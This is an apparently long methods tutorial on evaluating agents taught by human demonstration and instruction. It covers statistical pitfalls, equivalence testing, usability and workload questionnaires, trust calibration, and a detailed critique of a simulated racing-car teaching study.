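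A good test separates the intended goal from the features that accompanied it in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls situations that do this "proxy-distinguishing". Suppose every sharp bend on the training track has a red and white kerb. A car that has learned to slow down for bends and one that has learned to slow down for kerbs will drive identical laps. Testing them on more tracks won't reveal the difference if the same software drew those tracks and put a kerb on every sharp bend. The researchers need a sharp bend without a kerb and a straight with one. Before testing, they should list the features the demonstrations had in common and build a setting that separates each one from the intended goal.

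### Runs do not replace teachers

A simulated car can complete thousands of runs overnight, which helps researchers compare two particular cars. According to *Physical AI*, reliably distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent runs of each agent. But a comparison of two teaching systems still depends on the number of teachers, and ignoring this can produce a false finding.

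Suppose two teaching systems are equally good. Four teachers use each system, and every car then makes 100 runs. A car's speed varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 10.

| System | Average speed of each teacher's car | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 38, 46, 50, 58 | 48 |
| B | 44, 50, 56, 62 | 53 |

An analyst who treats these as 400 independent runs per system gets a standard error of only 0.86 for the gap of 5. (The standard error is the typical amount the gap would vary by chance if researchers repeated the study.) A gap of 5.8 standard errors would occur by chance in fewer than one in a million studies, so the analyst concludes that system B is better. If the analyst instead compares four cars with four cars, the standard error is 5.7. The gap is then only 0.88 standard errors, and one at least that large would occur by chance in about four out of ten studies.

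The finding is false because system B happened to get slightly better teachers. Nor is it a rare accident. If teachers' cars differ with a standard deviation of 8, about what the table shows, treating runs as independent will produce a "significant" difference between two identical systems roughly three times in four. The uncertainty in a group's average, expressed as a variance, is

8²/4 + 10²/400 = 16 + 0.25.

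The 16 comes from differences between the four teachers, and the 0.25 from variation between runs. Running each car 10,000 times would nearly eliminate the 0.25 but leave the 16 unchanged. Using eight teachers instead of four would halve the total.

### A model with a term for each teacher

The simplest remedy is to average each car's runs and analyse one number per teacher. A *mixed-effects model* does the same job while keeping the individual runs, which is useful when researchers test cars under several conditions or on tracks of different difficulty. Zhu and colleagues used one for the racing cars. With two test conditions, it is

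y = β₀ + β₁A + β₂C + β₃(A × C) + u_p + v_t + ε

- y is the score of one run.
- A is 0 for a car taught with the baseline and 1 for a car taught with the new system.
- C is 0 on unseen tracks and 1 on the training track with noisy steering.
- β₀ is the average score of baseline cars on unseen tracks.
- β₁ is the new system's advantage on unseen tracks.
- β₂ is the change in baseline cars' scores between unseen tracks and the noisy training track.
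- β₃ is the change in the new system's advantage between those conditions, so its advantage on the noisy track is β₁ + β₃.
- u_p is how much better or worse the car of teacher p is than others in its group, and is the same for all of that car's runs.
- v_t is how much easier or harder track t is than average, and is the same for every car.
- ε is the variation left over in a single run.

For example, let β₀ be 30 and β₁ be 8. A car taught with the new system should average 38 on unseen tracks. If its teacher is better than most (u_p = 4), the track is hard (v_t = −6) and the run goes slightly better than expected (ε = 1), it scores 38 + 4 − 6 + 1 = 37.

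The β terms are *fixed effects*, the quantities the study is meant to estimate. The u and v terms are *random effects*. The model treats the teachers and tracks as samples from larger populations and estimates how widely those populations vary. If car averages differ widely within each group, the estimated spread of u_p is large, and the uncertainty about β₁ increases accordingly. In the example with eight teachers, the model would give essentially the same answer as comparing the four car averages in one group with the four in the other.

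This version gives each teacher a single u_p for all conditions. If some cars do well on unseen tracks but badly with noisy steering, it will tend to understate the uncertainty, and researchers should add a term for each combination of teacher and condition. If every car drives on the same tracks, an easy track helps both groups equally. But the new system could still happen to suit the ten tracks chosen, and more runs on those tracks would not reveal that.

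Researchers can also estimate uncertainty by *resampling*. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) reports 420 real-robot trials in 28 blocks, each with its own instruction and layout, and estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole blocks at random rather than single trials. The equivalent in a teaching study is to draw teachers at random, keeping all of each teacher's runs together. However, *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) warns that uncertainty estimates that correct for grouped data can be unreliable when there are few groups.

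### When "no difference" is the claim

Researchers often want to show that two systems are equally good, for instance that a new one improves robustness without making cars slower on the training track. A non-significant difference between the systems is not enough to show this.

Suppose 17 teachers use each system and the new system's cars are faster by 2 on average, with a standard error of 4. The difference is not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval (the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data) runs from about −6 to 10, so the new system could be much better or noticeably worse.

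The *two one-sided tests* procedure, or TOST, reverses the usual burden of proof by requiring evidence that two systems are equivalent. Researchers first choose a margin, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. They then run one test of whether the true difference is above minus the margin and another of whether it is below plus the margin. They may call the systems equivalent within that margin only if both tests succeed. For groups of this size, each test succeeds if the observed difference is at least 1.69 standard errors inside its limit.

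| Margin | Standard errors above the lower limit | Standard errors below the upper limit | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (2 + 5)/4 = 1.75 | (5 − 2)/4 = 0.75 | Not shown |
| 8 | (2 + 8)/4 = 2.50 | (8 − 2)/4 = 1.50 | Not shown |
| 9 | (2 + 9)/4 = 2.75 | (9 − 2)/4 = 1.75 | Yes, within 9 |

Every row uses the same data, so a researcher who picks the margin after seeing the data can get almost any verdict. Even a margin chosen in advance needs a justification. Zhu and colleagues used a margin of 9 to call their two systems equivalent on the training track, but they report an advantage of 8.1 on unseen tracks as a finding. By that margin, a difference of 8.1 would be too small to matter.

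Narrower equivalence margins require more teachers. If the two systems were truly identical and cars varied as much as in this example, researchers would need more than 90 teachers per group for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5.

### Averages and worst cases

The same average success rate can describe a policy that works equally well from every starting position or one that fails from some of them. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two shirt-folding policies from five starting arrangements and found similar overall success rates of 72% and 80%. Both policies always succeeded from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from one. Anyone relying on either policy would need to know where it tends to fail, which the averages don't show.

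Researchers should therefore also report the results for each kind of setting and the share of runs below some minimum standard. The worst run is less useful, because it tends to get worse as a car makes more runs. The score that 90% of runs exceed is steadier. Showing each teacher's car separately also helps, since a system that usually produces good cars may occasionally produce a hopeless one.

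A car that completes n independent runs without failing could still have a true failure rate as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), with 95% confidence. This upper bound is 13.9% after 20 runs and 5.8% after 50, and it applies only to settings like those tested. To find rare failures, researchers can have a computer search for starting positions or disturbances that make the agent fail. This reveals that failures exist and what they look like, but not how often they would occur in normal use, because the search deliberately targets conditions that cause failure.

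### The limits of simulation

A simulator is the real environment for a car that will only ever drive in a game, but for a physical robot it is an approximation that can overestimate or underestimate performance. The Toyota researchers expected higher scores in simulation, where conditions are more predictable, but on two tasks every policy did better in reality. In one task, turning a mug the right way up, the simulator stopped each run after a fixed time, while human operators let the robot finish in the real runs. When the researchers applied the same time limit to the real runs, success fell to a similarly low level. They have not explained the result on the other task, which involved placing a kiwi fruit on a table.

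Some runs on the physical robot are therefore necessary, and the choice of runs matters. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) generated 600 disturbances for a wheeled robot in simulation and picked 60 to repeat on the real one. The 60 included some that the simulated robot had handled and some that had made it fail. Repeating only the failures would have revealed the simulator's false alarms but not the failures it had missed.

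## Measuring usability, perceived performance and trust

Scored runs don't measure how hard the teaching was, how good the teacher thinks the agent is, or whether the teacher would rely on it. To learn these things, researchers have to ask the teacher or watch what the teacher chooses to do. They usually ask everything on one questionnaire straight after the teaching, so the answers can influence one another. For example, someone whose car has just completed a good lap may rate the whole session more favourably, including the buttons they used. Tarakli and Di Nuovo (2023), in *User Perception of Teachable Robots*, cite an earlier experiment with a care robot in which perceived success affected ratings of trust and usability more than the teaching method did.

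### Usability

The usual usability questionnaire is the System Usability Scale (SUS), which John Brooke published in 1996. Respondents rate ten statements about the system from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are positive and score the rating minus 1, while the even-numbered ones are negative and score 5 minus the rating. Each statement therefore contributes 0 to 4 points, and researchers multiply the total by 2.5 to get a score from 0 to 100.

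An invented teacher of the racing car might answer like this:

| Statement, in short | Rating | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. I would like to use it often | 4 | 3 |
| 2. It is needlessly complex | 2 | 3 |
| 3. It is easy to use | 4 | 3 |
| 4. I would need a technical person's help | 4 | 1 |
| 5. Its functions fit together well | 4 | 3 |
| 6. It is too inconsistent | 2 | 3 |
| 7. Most people would learn it quickly | 4 | 3 |
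| 8. It is cumbersome | 3 | 2 |
| 9. I felt confident using it | 3 | 2 |
| 10. I had to learn a lot first | 2 | 3 |

The points add up to 26, and 26 × 2.5 gives a score of 65, which is not a percentage. In industrial studies about half of all systems score above 68, so 65 is slightly below the middle. The total also doesn't show the answer to statement 4, which may matter more than the other nine if the system is meant for people with no technical person to call.

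The statements refer to "this system", which a teacher could take to mean the teaching program, the car, or both. Researchers can use the program's name instead, since similar substitutions elsewhere have not noticeably changed scores. Brooke's definition of usability includes the quality of what users produce, but none of the ten statements covers that quality.

Brooke called the scale "quick and dirty". The HRI Scale Database's *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2025), an entry in an online catalogue of questionnaires for human-robot interaction, lists the original paper as meeting only 3 of 13 items on a checklist of good practice, and notes that Brooke reported no test of reliability or validity. Later researchers filled much of that gap, finding that each person's answers to the ten statements tend to be consistent with one another, with a reliability of about 0.9 out of 1.

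Researchers should also publish their scoring method. In their racing-car study, Zhu and colleagues report an average SUS score of 27.8 for both of their teaching systems, but they do not say how they calculated it. On the 0–100 scale, that would be very poor. If they left out the final multiplication by 2.5, it corresponds to about 69.5, which is ordinary. If they added up the raw ratings without reversing the even-numbered ones, it means almost nothing, because a teacher who rated every positive statement 5 and every negative statement 1 would get the same total, 30, as a teacher who did the opposite. Their conclusion that the new system is no less usable depends on which method they used.

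### Workload

A system can be easy to understand but exhausting to use, so researchers also measure workload, often with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland published in 1988. Respondents rate six aspects of the work from 0 to 100. In the full version, they also go through all 15 pairs of aspects and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they pick an aspect becomes its weight.

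| Aspect | Rating | Times picked |
|---|---|---|
| Frustration | 80 | 5 |
| Mental demand | 70 | 4 |
| Own performance (high means poor) | 40 | 3 |
| Effort | 60 | 2 |
| Time pressure | 30 | 1 |
| Physical demand | 20 | 0 |

For this invented teacher, the weighted score is (80×5 + 70×4 + 40×3 + 60×2 + 30×1 + 20×0) / 15 = 63.3. Many researchers skip the comparisons and take a plain average, which here is 50. Both methods are acceptable, but a 50 in one study and a 63 in another could come from the same experience.

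The index includes respondents' ratings of their own performance, so a teacher whose car keeps crashing will report a higher workload even if the teaching itself was easy. Reporting the six ratings separately avoids this problem. A low workload score can also mean that the teacher made little effort, for example by stopping after one careless lap.

In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, a longer account of their robot-arm study, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) modelled some of their questions on the NASA Task Load Index and used a seven-point scale. Answers to such questions can be informative within a study, but they aren't comparable with workload scores from other studies.

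### Asking how good the agent is

Perceived performance depends heavily on the question users are asked. In the earlier invented example, a car handles every starting position on its training track but only a third of those elsewhere, and its teacher has watched four successful runs on the training track.

| Question | A well-judged answer | What else affects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many of the laps you watched did it finish? | Four out of four | Memory and attention |
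| From how many of ten starting positions will it finish a lap on a new track? | Three or four | Guesses about other tracks and about how machines learn |
| Does it drive better than you do? | Depends on the teacher | The teacher's own skill, and modesty |

In the racing-car study, the two groups of teachers gave significantly different ratings for the training track but not for unseen tracks. If Zhu and colleagues had asked about only one kind of track, their conclusion about whether teachers noticed any difference would have depended on which kind they chose.

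Asking people to compare an agent with themselves gives everyone a reference point, but the reference point differs from person to person. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had people correct an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava, then rate its skill from 1 (much worse than mine) through 4 (the same) to 7 (much better). Average ratings were below 4, which did not surprise the researchers, because they had designed the game so that people could easily spot the agent's mistakes. A 3 from an excellent player may describe a better agent than a 5 from a poor player. Researchers can work out which agent is better if they also score each person's own play.

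Users' ratings can also depend on when they are asked. Bobu and colleagues asked participants the same eight questions twice, once after they had finished teaching and again after showing them a picture of what the robot had learned. Seeing the picture tended to strengthen participants' belief that they had taught well. The earlier answers describe what participants believed while teaching, when that belief could still affect whether they continued or stopped, but the later answers are partly a judgment of the picture.

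### How the teaching method changes the experience

*Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction* (Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) compared four ways for an agent to take advice. Machine-learning novices, 24 in one experiment and 30 in another, used arrow keys to guide agents through a partly visible Minecraft maze. One agent followed each piece of advice for a single step, and another for five. A third waited two seconds before taking its single step. The fourth followed advice only 60% of the time. Everyone taught all four agents, rated each from 0 to 10 on qualities such as intelligence and speed of response, and rated their own frustration.

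The unreliable agent generally got the worst ratings. When people explained what had frustrated them, they most often mentioned whether the agent did as they told it (67% in the first experiment and 50% in the second). In the second experiment, the maze contained water that ended the attempt. There, the delayed agent took much longer to train than the one-step agent but caused the least frustration, so judging the agents by training time alone would have missed this advantage. Srivastava and colleagues recommend a short delay in such settings because it gives the teacher time to decide what to advise next.

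The same experiment shows that people's judgments of agents can depend on how the question is asked. People rated the one-step and delayed agents as the most intelligent right after teaching them, but put the five-step agent at or near the top when they ranked all four at the end. An immediate rating mostly reflects the session just finished, while a ranking depends on memory and comparisons between agents. Fatigue can affect both. In the first experiment, people gave less advice to most of the agents they taught later in the session, and the researchers suspected that they were tired or had lost interest.

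In studies like this, a teaching method may get better ratings only because it produces a better agent. Tarakli and Di Nuovo removed that possibility by fixing the robot's performance in advance. Their 138 respondents, recruited from people aged 18 to 26, watched videos of an experimenter teaching a small robot. Some saw the experimenter give good-or-bad feedback, some saw the experimenter choose between pairs of simulated runs, and a control group saw the robot download a ready-made program. The researchers secretly controlled the robot, so everyone assigned the same task saw it reach the same skill level and perform the same four test runs: two successes, one ambiguous run and one failure.

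Respondents found the robot more responsive when it received good-or-bad feedback than when it downloaded a program (8.14 versus 7.33 on a scale from 2 to 10). But the two questions that made up this score had a reliability of only 0.6, below the 0.7 that Tarakli and Di Nuovo set as acceptable. The teaching method had no significant effect on how intelligent or likeable the robot seemed. Respondents also tended to rate both kinds of teaching as easier than the download, but the differences were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. None of the respondents had taught anything themselves, so their ratings of ease are first impressions, and a method that looks easy on video may become tedious after many button presses.

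### Trust as an answer and as a choice

Trust is willingness to rely on the agent. An easy way to measure it is to have people rate a statement such as "I trust the robot to do the task on its own." But they have nothing at stake when they answer, and two people who trust the robot equally may give different ratings.

Researchers can instead offer a choice with consequences. Solomon and colleagues told participants that their bonus would depend on the score in the next round, then let them choose whether to play it themselves or have the agent play. People are less likely to choose the agent out of politeness when doing so could cost them money. But the choice also depends on how well participants expect to play. Someone who expects to score 9, and expects the agent to score 8, should play the round herself however much she trusts the agent.

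A single choice also gives only a yes or a no from each person, so a series of choices would reveal more. A teacher could choose between a guaranteed 20 cents and a dollar paid only if the car finishes a lap on a new track, then between a guaranteed 30 cents and the same bet, and so on. If she switches to the guaranteed money at about 60 cents, she probably puts the car's chances at around 60%, or somewhat higher if she dislikes gambling.

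People can report more trust in the tool that serves them worse. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people 24 photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI recommended an answer for each photograph and was wrong on six. It explained its recommendations by showing four similar plates for half the photographs and by listing the ingredients it had recognised for the other half. The table gives the results for the 65 people who saw both kinds of explanation.

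| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People trusted the AI more with ingredient lists than with similar plates, and more of them went along with its mistakes. Both differences were statistically significant. Overall accuracy doesn't show the problem because the AI was usually right. Weighting the last two rows by 75% and 25% gives an overall accuracy of 74% for similar plates and 73% for ingredient lists. A researcher who looked only at trust and overall accuracy would probably have chosen the ingredient lists.

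The ranking by trust also changed with the task. In a separate experiment with 183 people, Buçinca and colleagues used a common substitute for the real task, in which participants predict the AI's answer instead of giving their own. These participants trusted the version with similar plates more, by 3.55 to 3.40. Buçinca and colleagues suspect this is because predicting the AI's answer forces people to study the explanation, while people deciding for themselves can skip it and accept the recommendation. When 11 further people did the real task while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the similar plates, as in the substitute task. That group is tiny, but researchers who ask teachers to think aloud should bear in mind that doing so may change how they teach.

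The participants used an AI but did not teach one, and the gap in trust was only a quarter of a point. However, Buçinca and colleagues repeated both online experiments and got the same main results. Solomon and colleagues later found something similar with people who had corrected an agent. These people were about equally satisfied with the displays they saw, although some displays helped them judge the agent's progress better than others.

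### Calibration

Calibration is the degree to which trust, or perceived performance, rises and falls with measured performance. Average trust is not enough to determine it. Suppose car A finishes nine of ten laps on unseen tracks and car B finishes three. Two groups of users watch both cars and predict how many laps each will finish.

| | Car A | Car B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laps finished | 9 | 3 | 6 |
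| Group 1's prediction | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Group 2's prediction | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The groups have the same average trust, but only group 1 can tell the cars apart. Suppose every user finishes five laps in ten when driving by hand, and lets a car drive only if they expect it to do better. Group 1 lets car A drive and takes over from car B, finishing 9 + 5 = 14 laps out of 20. Group 2 lets both cars drive and finishes 9 + 3 = 12.

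A group that predicted seven laps and one lap would also tell the cars apart, but would underestimate each by two laps. A correlation between predictions and results would not show the underestimate, so researchers should also report the average error. This requires predictions in the same units as the results. A trust rating of 5 out of 7 does not correspond to any number of laps, so researchers can check whether such ratings rise with performance, but not whether they are too high.

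In a teaching study, each person usually judges only their own agent, so researchers have to assess calibration by comparing teachers. Bobu and colleagues found some calibration when they compared participants who had done better than average on all three features they taught with the rest. Before seeing the results, the better teachers were more certain that the robot had learned correctly (p = 0.001). They were also more inclined to think they had succeeded, and found teaching easier (p = 0.02 for each). These results are a reason not to dismiss teachers' opinions altogether. But the study was small, and with up to eleven questions to test, only the result for certainty would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

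Small samples make it very hard to tell how well teachers judge their agents. If ratings and scores correlate at 0.4 among 17 teachers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.74, so the teachers might have no insight or a great deal. The correlation will also be low if all the agents are about equally good, even if the teachers are good judges. Asking each teacher to judge several other agents, some good and some bad, would help with both problems.

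### What people do with a success rate

An obvious way to improve calibration is to give people performance figures. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how non-experts use these figures. A robot foundation model is a large model that lets a robot attempt many tasks on request, including ones nobody has tested. The researchers recruited 112 people online and analysed answers from 101. Each person considered 16 household tasks from published robot tests, such as moving a can of soup to the refrigerator.

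For each task, participants could receive up to four pieces of information:

- the robot's estimate of its success rate
- its estimate of how it was most likely to fail
- its real success rate on a similar task
- a real failure on a similar task

The "estimates" were real test results. Participants saw all 16 combinations of information, including one with none, each with a different task. They rated their confidence and trust, then watched a video of the robot succeeding or failing. The researchers chose the video at random, with the chance of showing a success equal to the task's real success rate.

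People interpreted the success rates much as an expert would, reporting more trust and comfort when the rates were higher. Failure descriptions did not make them more comfortable, which is reasonable because the descriptions told them what could go wrong, such as the robot dropping the pan lid. Most people still found the descriptions useful (63% for the estimated failure and 71% for the real one), but more found the success rates useful (79% and 84%).

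Participants understood the numbers but still did not predict outcomes well. Only the estimated success rate significantly improved their predictions, and with it they were right 61.9% of the time. The 16 tasks had an average success rate of about 66%, so always predicting success would have been slightly more accurate. Predicting success only when a task's rate was above 50% would have been right about 76% of the time.

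Part of this shortfall may come from the wording. Sheidlower and colleagues inferred predictions from people's responses to the statement "I am confident the robot will be able to successfully perform this task" instead of asking for a yes-or-no prediction. They counted agreement as a prediction of success, and every other answer, including a neutral one, as a prediction of failure. A person who thought success was likely but would not say they were confident was therefore counted as predicting failure. The study also found that when people reported the highest confidence, the estimated success rate averaged only about 76%. The researchers see this as a possible miscalibration. They may well be right, but we cannot tell from these data, because "strongly agree" does not correspond to a particular success rate.

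Participants also wanted to know things that a success rate doesn't show, such as how fast the robot works and how bad a failure could be. Sheidlower and colleagues put similar questions to 14 people who watched a real robot arm shelving soup cans in a university lobby, and one of them worried about a can landing on a ceramic tile floor. They recommend that developers publish the most common and the worst failures alongside success rates. Researchers could also ask teachers "How is your car most likely to fail on a new track?" and compare the answers with the recorded failures. A teacher who overestimates the car by two laps but knows that it runs wide on sharp right-hand bends can at least see what to teach next.

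## A complete study worked through: teaching a simulated racing car

The racing-car study by Zhu and colleagues collected robustness scores, usability ratings and opinions of the car from the same 34 teachers, so it is useful for checking whether these measures agree. The researchers concluded that their teaching system, InterPReT (Interactive Policy Restructuring and Training), produces more robust cars, and that teachers notice an improvement on the track they used but not the car's ability to drive on others. The evidence for more robust cars is reasonably good, but the conclusion about what teachers failed to notice goes further than the data allow.

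### From an instruction to a policy

Imitation learning usually fits a neural network to demonstrations. The network is a general-purpose formula with thousands of adjustable numbers, called weights, and no single weight stands for anything a driver would recognise. InterPReT also fits weights to demonstrations, but it uses a much smaller formula, which a language model first writes based on what the teacher has said about driving.

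Zhu and colleagues call this formula a structured policy and define it as ⟨V, P, E, Θ⟩:

- V is a set of named features. Some are observations (current speed), some are actions (brake), and some lie in between (target speed).
- P is a set of operations, such as adding two numbers.
- E is the set of connections between features and operations.
- Θ gives each connection a weight.

The structure is sparse, meaning each feature connects only to the few others relevant to it. If the formula for braking contains only the car's speed and the bends ahead, the car cannot learn to brake in response to anything else.

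Suppose a teacher types "try to stay in the middle of the road". The instruction becomes a policy in five steps:

1. The language model (GPT-5 mini, from August 2025) lists the quantities it needs, such as the car's average sideways distance from the middle of the next stretch of track.
2. It writes a paragraph describing how they fit together, and fills in whatever the teacher left out. This teacher never mentioned which way to steer when the car drifts.
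3. It plans each connection and decides whether its weight should be positive or negative. One plan set steering to 0.30 × sideways distance − 0.40 × direction of the road − 0.20 × the car's heading.
4. It writes the program, with those weights as starting values.
5. The computer adjusts the weights until the program's actions match the demonstrated ones as closely as possible.

The researchers gave the language model a complete worked example from another task, landing a spacecraft, to show it what a good answer looks like. When a teacher adds an instruction, the system starts again from step 1, and the language model takes three to seven minutes to respond. A new demonstration requires only step 5, which takes about three minutes. Teachers can also withdraw an instruction or demonstration that turned out badly.

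The description from step 2 is also the summary that teachers can read. One summary gave a target speed of 25 near a sharp corner and 85 elsewhere, and used the name "border" for the sharp-corner marker. The teacher used this name in an instruction to accelerate fully when "border<0.4". The language model put that threshold straight into the program, so the teacher in effect edited code without knowing how to program.

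But the language model writes the summary before the computer fits the weights, so the summary can't reveal a fault that fitting introduces. *Structured Policies for Efficient Knowledge-Guided Learning from Humans* (Zhu, 2026), a master's thesis that includes the same study, describes such a fault from the pilot tests. The language model had connected steering to the car's rate of turn so that a negative weight would damp any wobble. But in the demonstrations people steered left while the car was turning left, so fitting made the weight positive and the car wobbled more. A teacher who read that steering was connected to rate of turn would have had no reason to suspect the fault.

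Teachers also can't use instructions to get driving that their demonstrations don't contain. If a teacher writes "go fast" but drives slowly, the car will treat that slow speed as fast.

### A speed controller in numbers

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the method with a policy that only keeps the car's speed steady. One of its eight weights sets the desired speed at 60. Two others, both 0.1, set how hard the car accelerates or brakes for each unit of difference between its actual and desired speed. The other five are 1 or −1. The table shows the calculation for a car going too slowly and, as an added case, one going too fast.

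| Quantity | How to calculate it | Current speed 40 | Current speed 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired speed | 60 × 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Difference | Desired − current | 20 | −10 |
| Shortfall | The difference, or 0 if it is negative | 20 | 0 |
| Excess | Minus the difference, or 0 if that is negative | 0 | 10 |
| Accelerator | 0.1 × shortfall | 2 | 0 |
| Brake | 0.1 × excess | 0 | 1 |

The published example gives an accelerator value of 0.2 at speed 40, which is 20 below the desired speed, but 20 × 0.1 is 2. A weight of 0.01 would give 0.2. The error doesn't affect the study's results, though it would matter to anyone who copied the example. The accelerator only goes from 0 to 1, so with a weight of 0.1 the car would accelerate fully whenever it was 10 or more below the desired speed.

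The demonstrations determine the numbers in the formula. A teacher who cruises at 70 will raise the desired speed from 60 towards 70, and one who brakes gently will reduce the weight on the brake. But a teacher who brakes for no reason halfway down a straight can't teach the car to brake there, because nothing in the formula represents that spot. The main reason to expect a structured policy to be robust is that it can't represent many of a lay teacher's mistakes.

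### What the teachers did, and how the cars scored

Seventeen people taught with InterPReT. The other 17 used the baseline that learns only from demonstrations, an ordinary neural network whose nearly 4,900 weights started at random values.

Each person taught and tested the car on a single track. They could choose the car's starting position, angle and speed for both demonstrations and tests. Some people who couldn't reliably finish a lap used this to teach the track in pieces. No one saw their car drive on any other track before deciding to stop.

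The score is the number of track tiles the car covers divided by the time it takes, with a cutoff at 40 seconds. A track counts as 1,000 tiles, so a car that finishes in 20 seconds scores 50. A car that covers half the track and then gets stuck in the grass scores 500/40 = 12.5. Failing to finish therefore lowers the score far more than driving a little slowly, and an average score reflects both. With these figures, a group's average could rise by 8 points if about 21 more runs in every 100 finished, without any car going faster.

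### How much more robust the cars were

The InterPReT cars averaged 51.5 on the taught track from an ordinary start, and the baseline cars averaged 49.6. The researchers then tested every finished car in three harder conditions. Each car made 470 runs on unseen tracks (47 starts on each of ten tracks). On the taught track, it made 46 runs from unusual starts and two with random noise added to its controls.

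| Test | InterPReT's advantage | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Taught track, ordinary start | 1.9 | −6.3 to 10.1 |
| Ten unseen tracks | 8.1 | 1.8 to 14.4 |
| Taught track, unusual starts | 8.5 | 0.9 to 16.0 |
| Taught track, noisy controls | 11.0 | 1.6 to 20.4 |

The interval in the first row comes from the published averages and standard deviations, and the researchers calculated the others with a mixed-effects model. All three advantages in the harder conditions are statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but none is secure. The largest is based on two runs per car, and every interval includes differences too small to matter much. The researchers' test also treats the spread between teachers as known, although they estimated it from 34 people. Allowing for that uncertainty would raise the corrected p-value for unseen tracks from 0.034 to about 0.048.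 Small studies tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, so the true advantage on unseen tracks is probably smaller than 8.1.

It is less clear that InterPReT helps *more* on unseen tracks than on the taught one. The researchers did not test whether the two advantages differ, and the groups count as equal on the taught track only within the chosen margin of 9. With a margin of 8.1, the same data would fail the equivalence test (p ≈ 0.07). The advantage on the taught track could be as large as the one on unseen tracks, in which case InterPReT produces better drivers everywhere. This uncertainty matters when judging what the teachers could have noticed, but hardly matters to someone who just wants a car that copes with new tracks.

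InterPReT teachers also gave less demonstration data, about 5,450 units compared with 9,700 (p = 0.02). Zhu and colleagues call these units demonstrations, but no one could drive thousands of laps in half an hour, so they must be recorded instants. At 25 instants per second, the totals are about 3.6 and 6.5 minutes of driving.

The researchers conclude that InterPReT needs less data, but they measured how much data people gave before choosing to stop. Baseline teachers may have kept driving well after extra laps stopped helping, and InterPReT teachers may have driven less because they spent time writing instructions and waiting for the language model. InterPReT sessions were longer on average, at 36 minutes against 28, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

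Zhu and colleagues scored every version of the InterPReT cars, but only on the taught track. Speed rose by about 1.2 points with each new version (95% interval 0.4 to 2.0), so teachers generally improved their cars. It is unknown whether the extra rounds also made the cars more robust. There is no matching analysis for the baseline group.

### Why a looser fit may drive better

The baseline cars copied their teachers much more closely than the InterPReT cars did, but drove worse on unseen tracks. Their average squared error on the demonstrations was about 0.001, compared with 0.02 for InterPReT. The square roots of these figures give typical errors of about 0.03 and 0.14 respectively, on pedals that run from 0 to 1.

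This looks like overfitting, where a policy learns accidental details of its examples along with the skill. A network with thousands of weights can lower its error on the demonstrations by reproducing a clumsy swerve at the third bend, but the swerve doesn't help on a new track. The comparison is only suggestive, however, because the two groups gave different demonstrations.

Earlier experiments in Zhu's thesis give a cleaner comparison, because both kinds of policy learned from the same laps by one researcher. With heavy noise on the controls, the structured policy kept about 65% of its reward, while the ordinary network's performance fell much more sharply. The teacher was the same, so this difference must come from the learning method. But that teacher was an expert who had also written long, precise instructions, including one to steer less at high speed. The lay teachers' instructions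 averaged 55 tokens, or roughly 40 words, and included "Desired speed is 70" and "Turn a corner".

The baseline might have done better with ordinary precautions against overfitting, so some of InterPReT's advantage may come from their absence. In the earlier experiments, Zhu held back a fifth of the demonstrations and kept the version of each policy that best predicted the held-out ones. In the user study, every car went through 800 rounds of fitting regardless of how much data it had. For an average baseline teacher, that meant about 42 passes over the same data.

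Another possibility is that most of the system's success came from the language model, which had already learned a good deal about driving. The policies that Zhu and colleagues retrained on the InterPReT group's demonstrations help to check this. For the policies without instructions, the language model wrote a structure on its own. For those without the structure, it used the instructions only to choose features for an ordinary network. The full system beat these policies, with p-values below 0.001 except against the uninstructed structure with noisy controls (p = 0.026).

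So the teachers' words helped, though these tests probably overstate the full system's advantage. The demonstrations suited that system because the teachers chose them while watching cars it produced, and stopped once those cars drove well enough. The researchers also seem to have used the same structure, written without instructions, for everyone. If that structure was poor, the tests would exaggerate the value of the instructions. A stronger language model might write a better structure without them.

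The starting weights that the language model chooses also matter. When Zhu replaced them with random ones in the earlier racing experiments, the average reward fell from 922 to 824, and rewards varied much more between tracks. How a car taught with InterPReT drives depends on the teacher's instructions, the teacher's own driving, and the language model's guesses about which way each connection should work.

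### Who taught which car

Four participants played video games every day or every other day, and all four were in the baseline group. Random allocation would put four such people in the same group about one time in ten, so this is bad luck and not a sign of a faulty procedure, but it could bias the comparison in either direction. Practised gamers probably drive better with a gamepad, which should have helped the baseline cars and made InterPReT's advantage look smaller than it is. But skilled drivers also leave the road less often, so their laps contain fewer examples of getting back onto it, which would make the baseline cars worse from unusual starts. Four gamers are too few to tell which effect was larger.

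The removal of one participant for having a very slow car is a bigger worry. The researchers report an overall average of 49.3 for 34 people, but the 34 people in the analysis average 50.5. Adding the removed car brings the average to exactly 49.3, so the calculation behind the exclusion must have included it. The car was 3.09 standard deviations below that average, only just past the cutoff of three.

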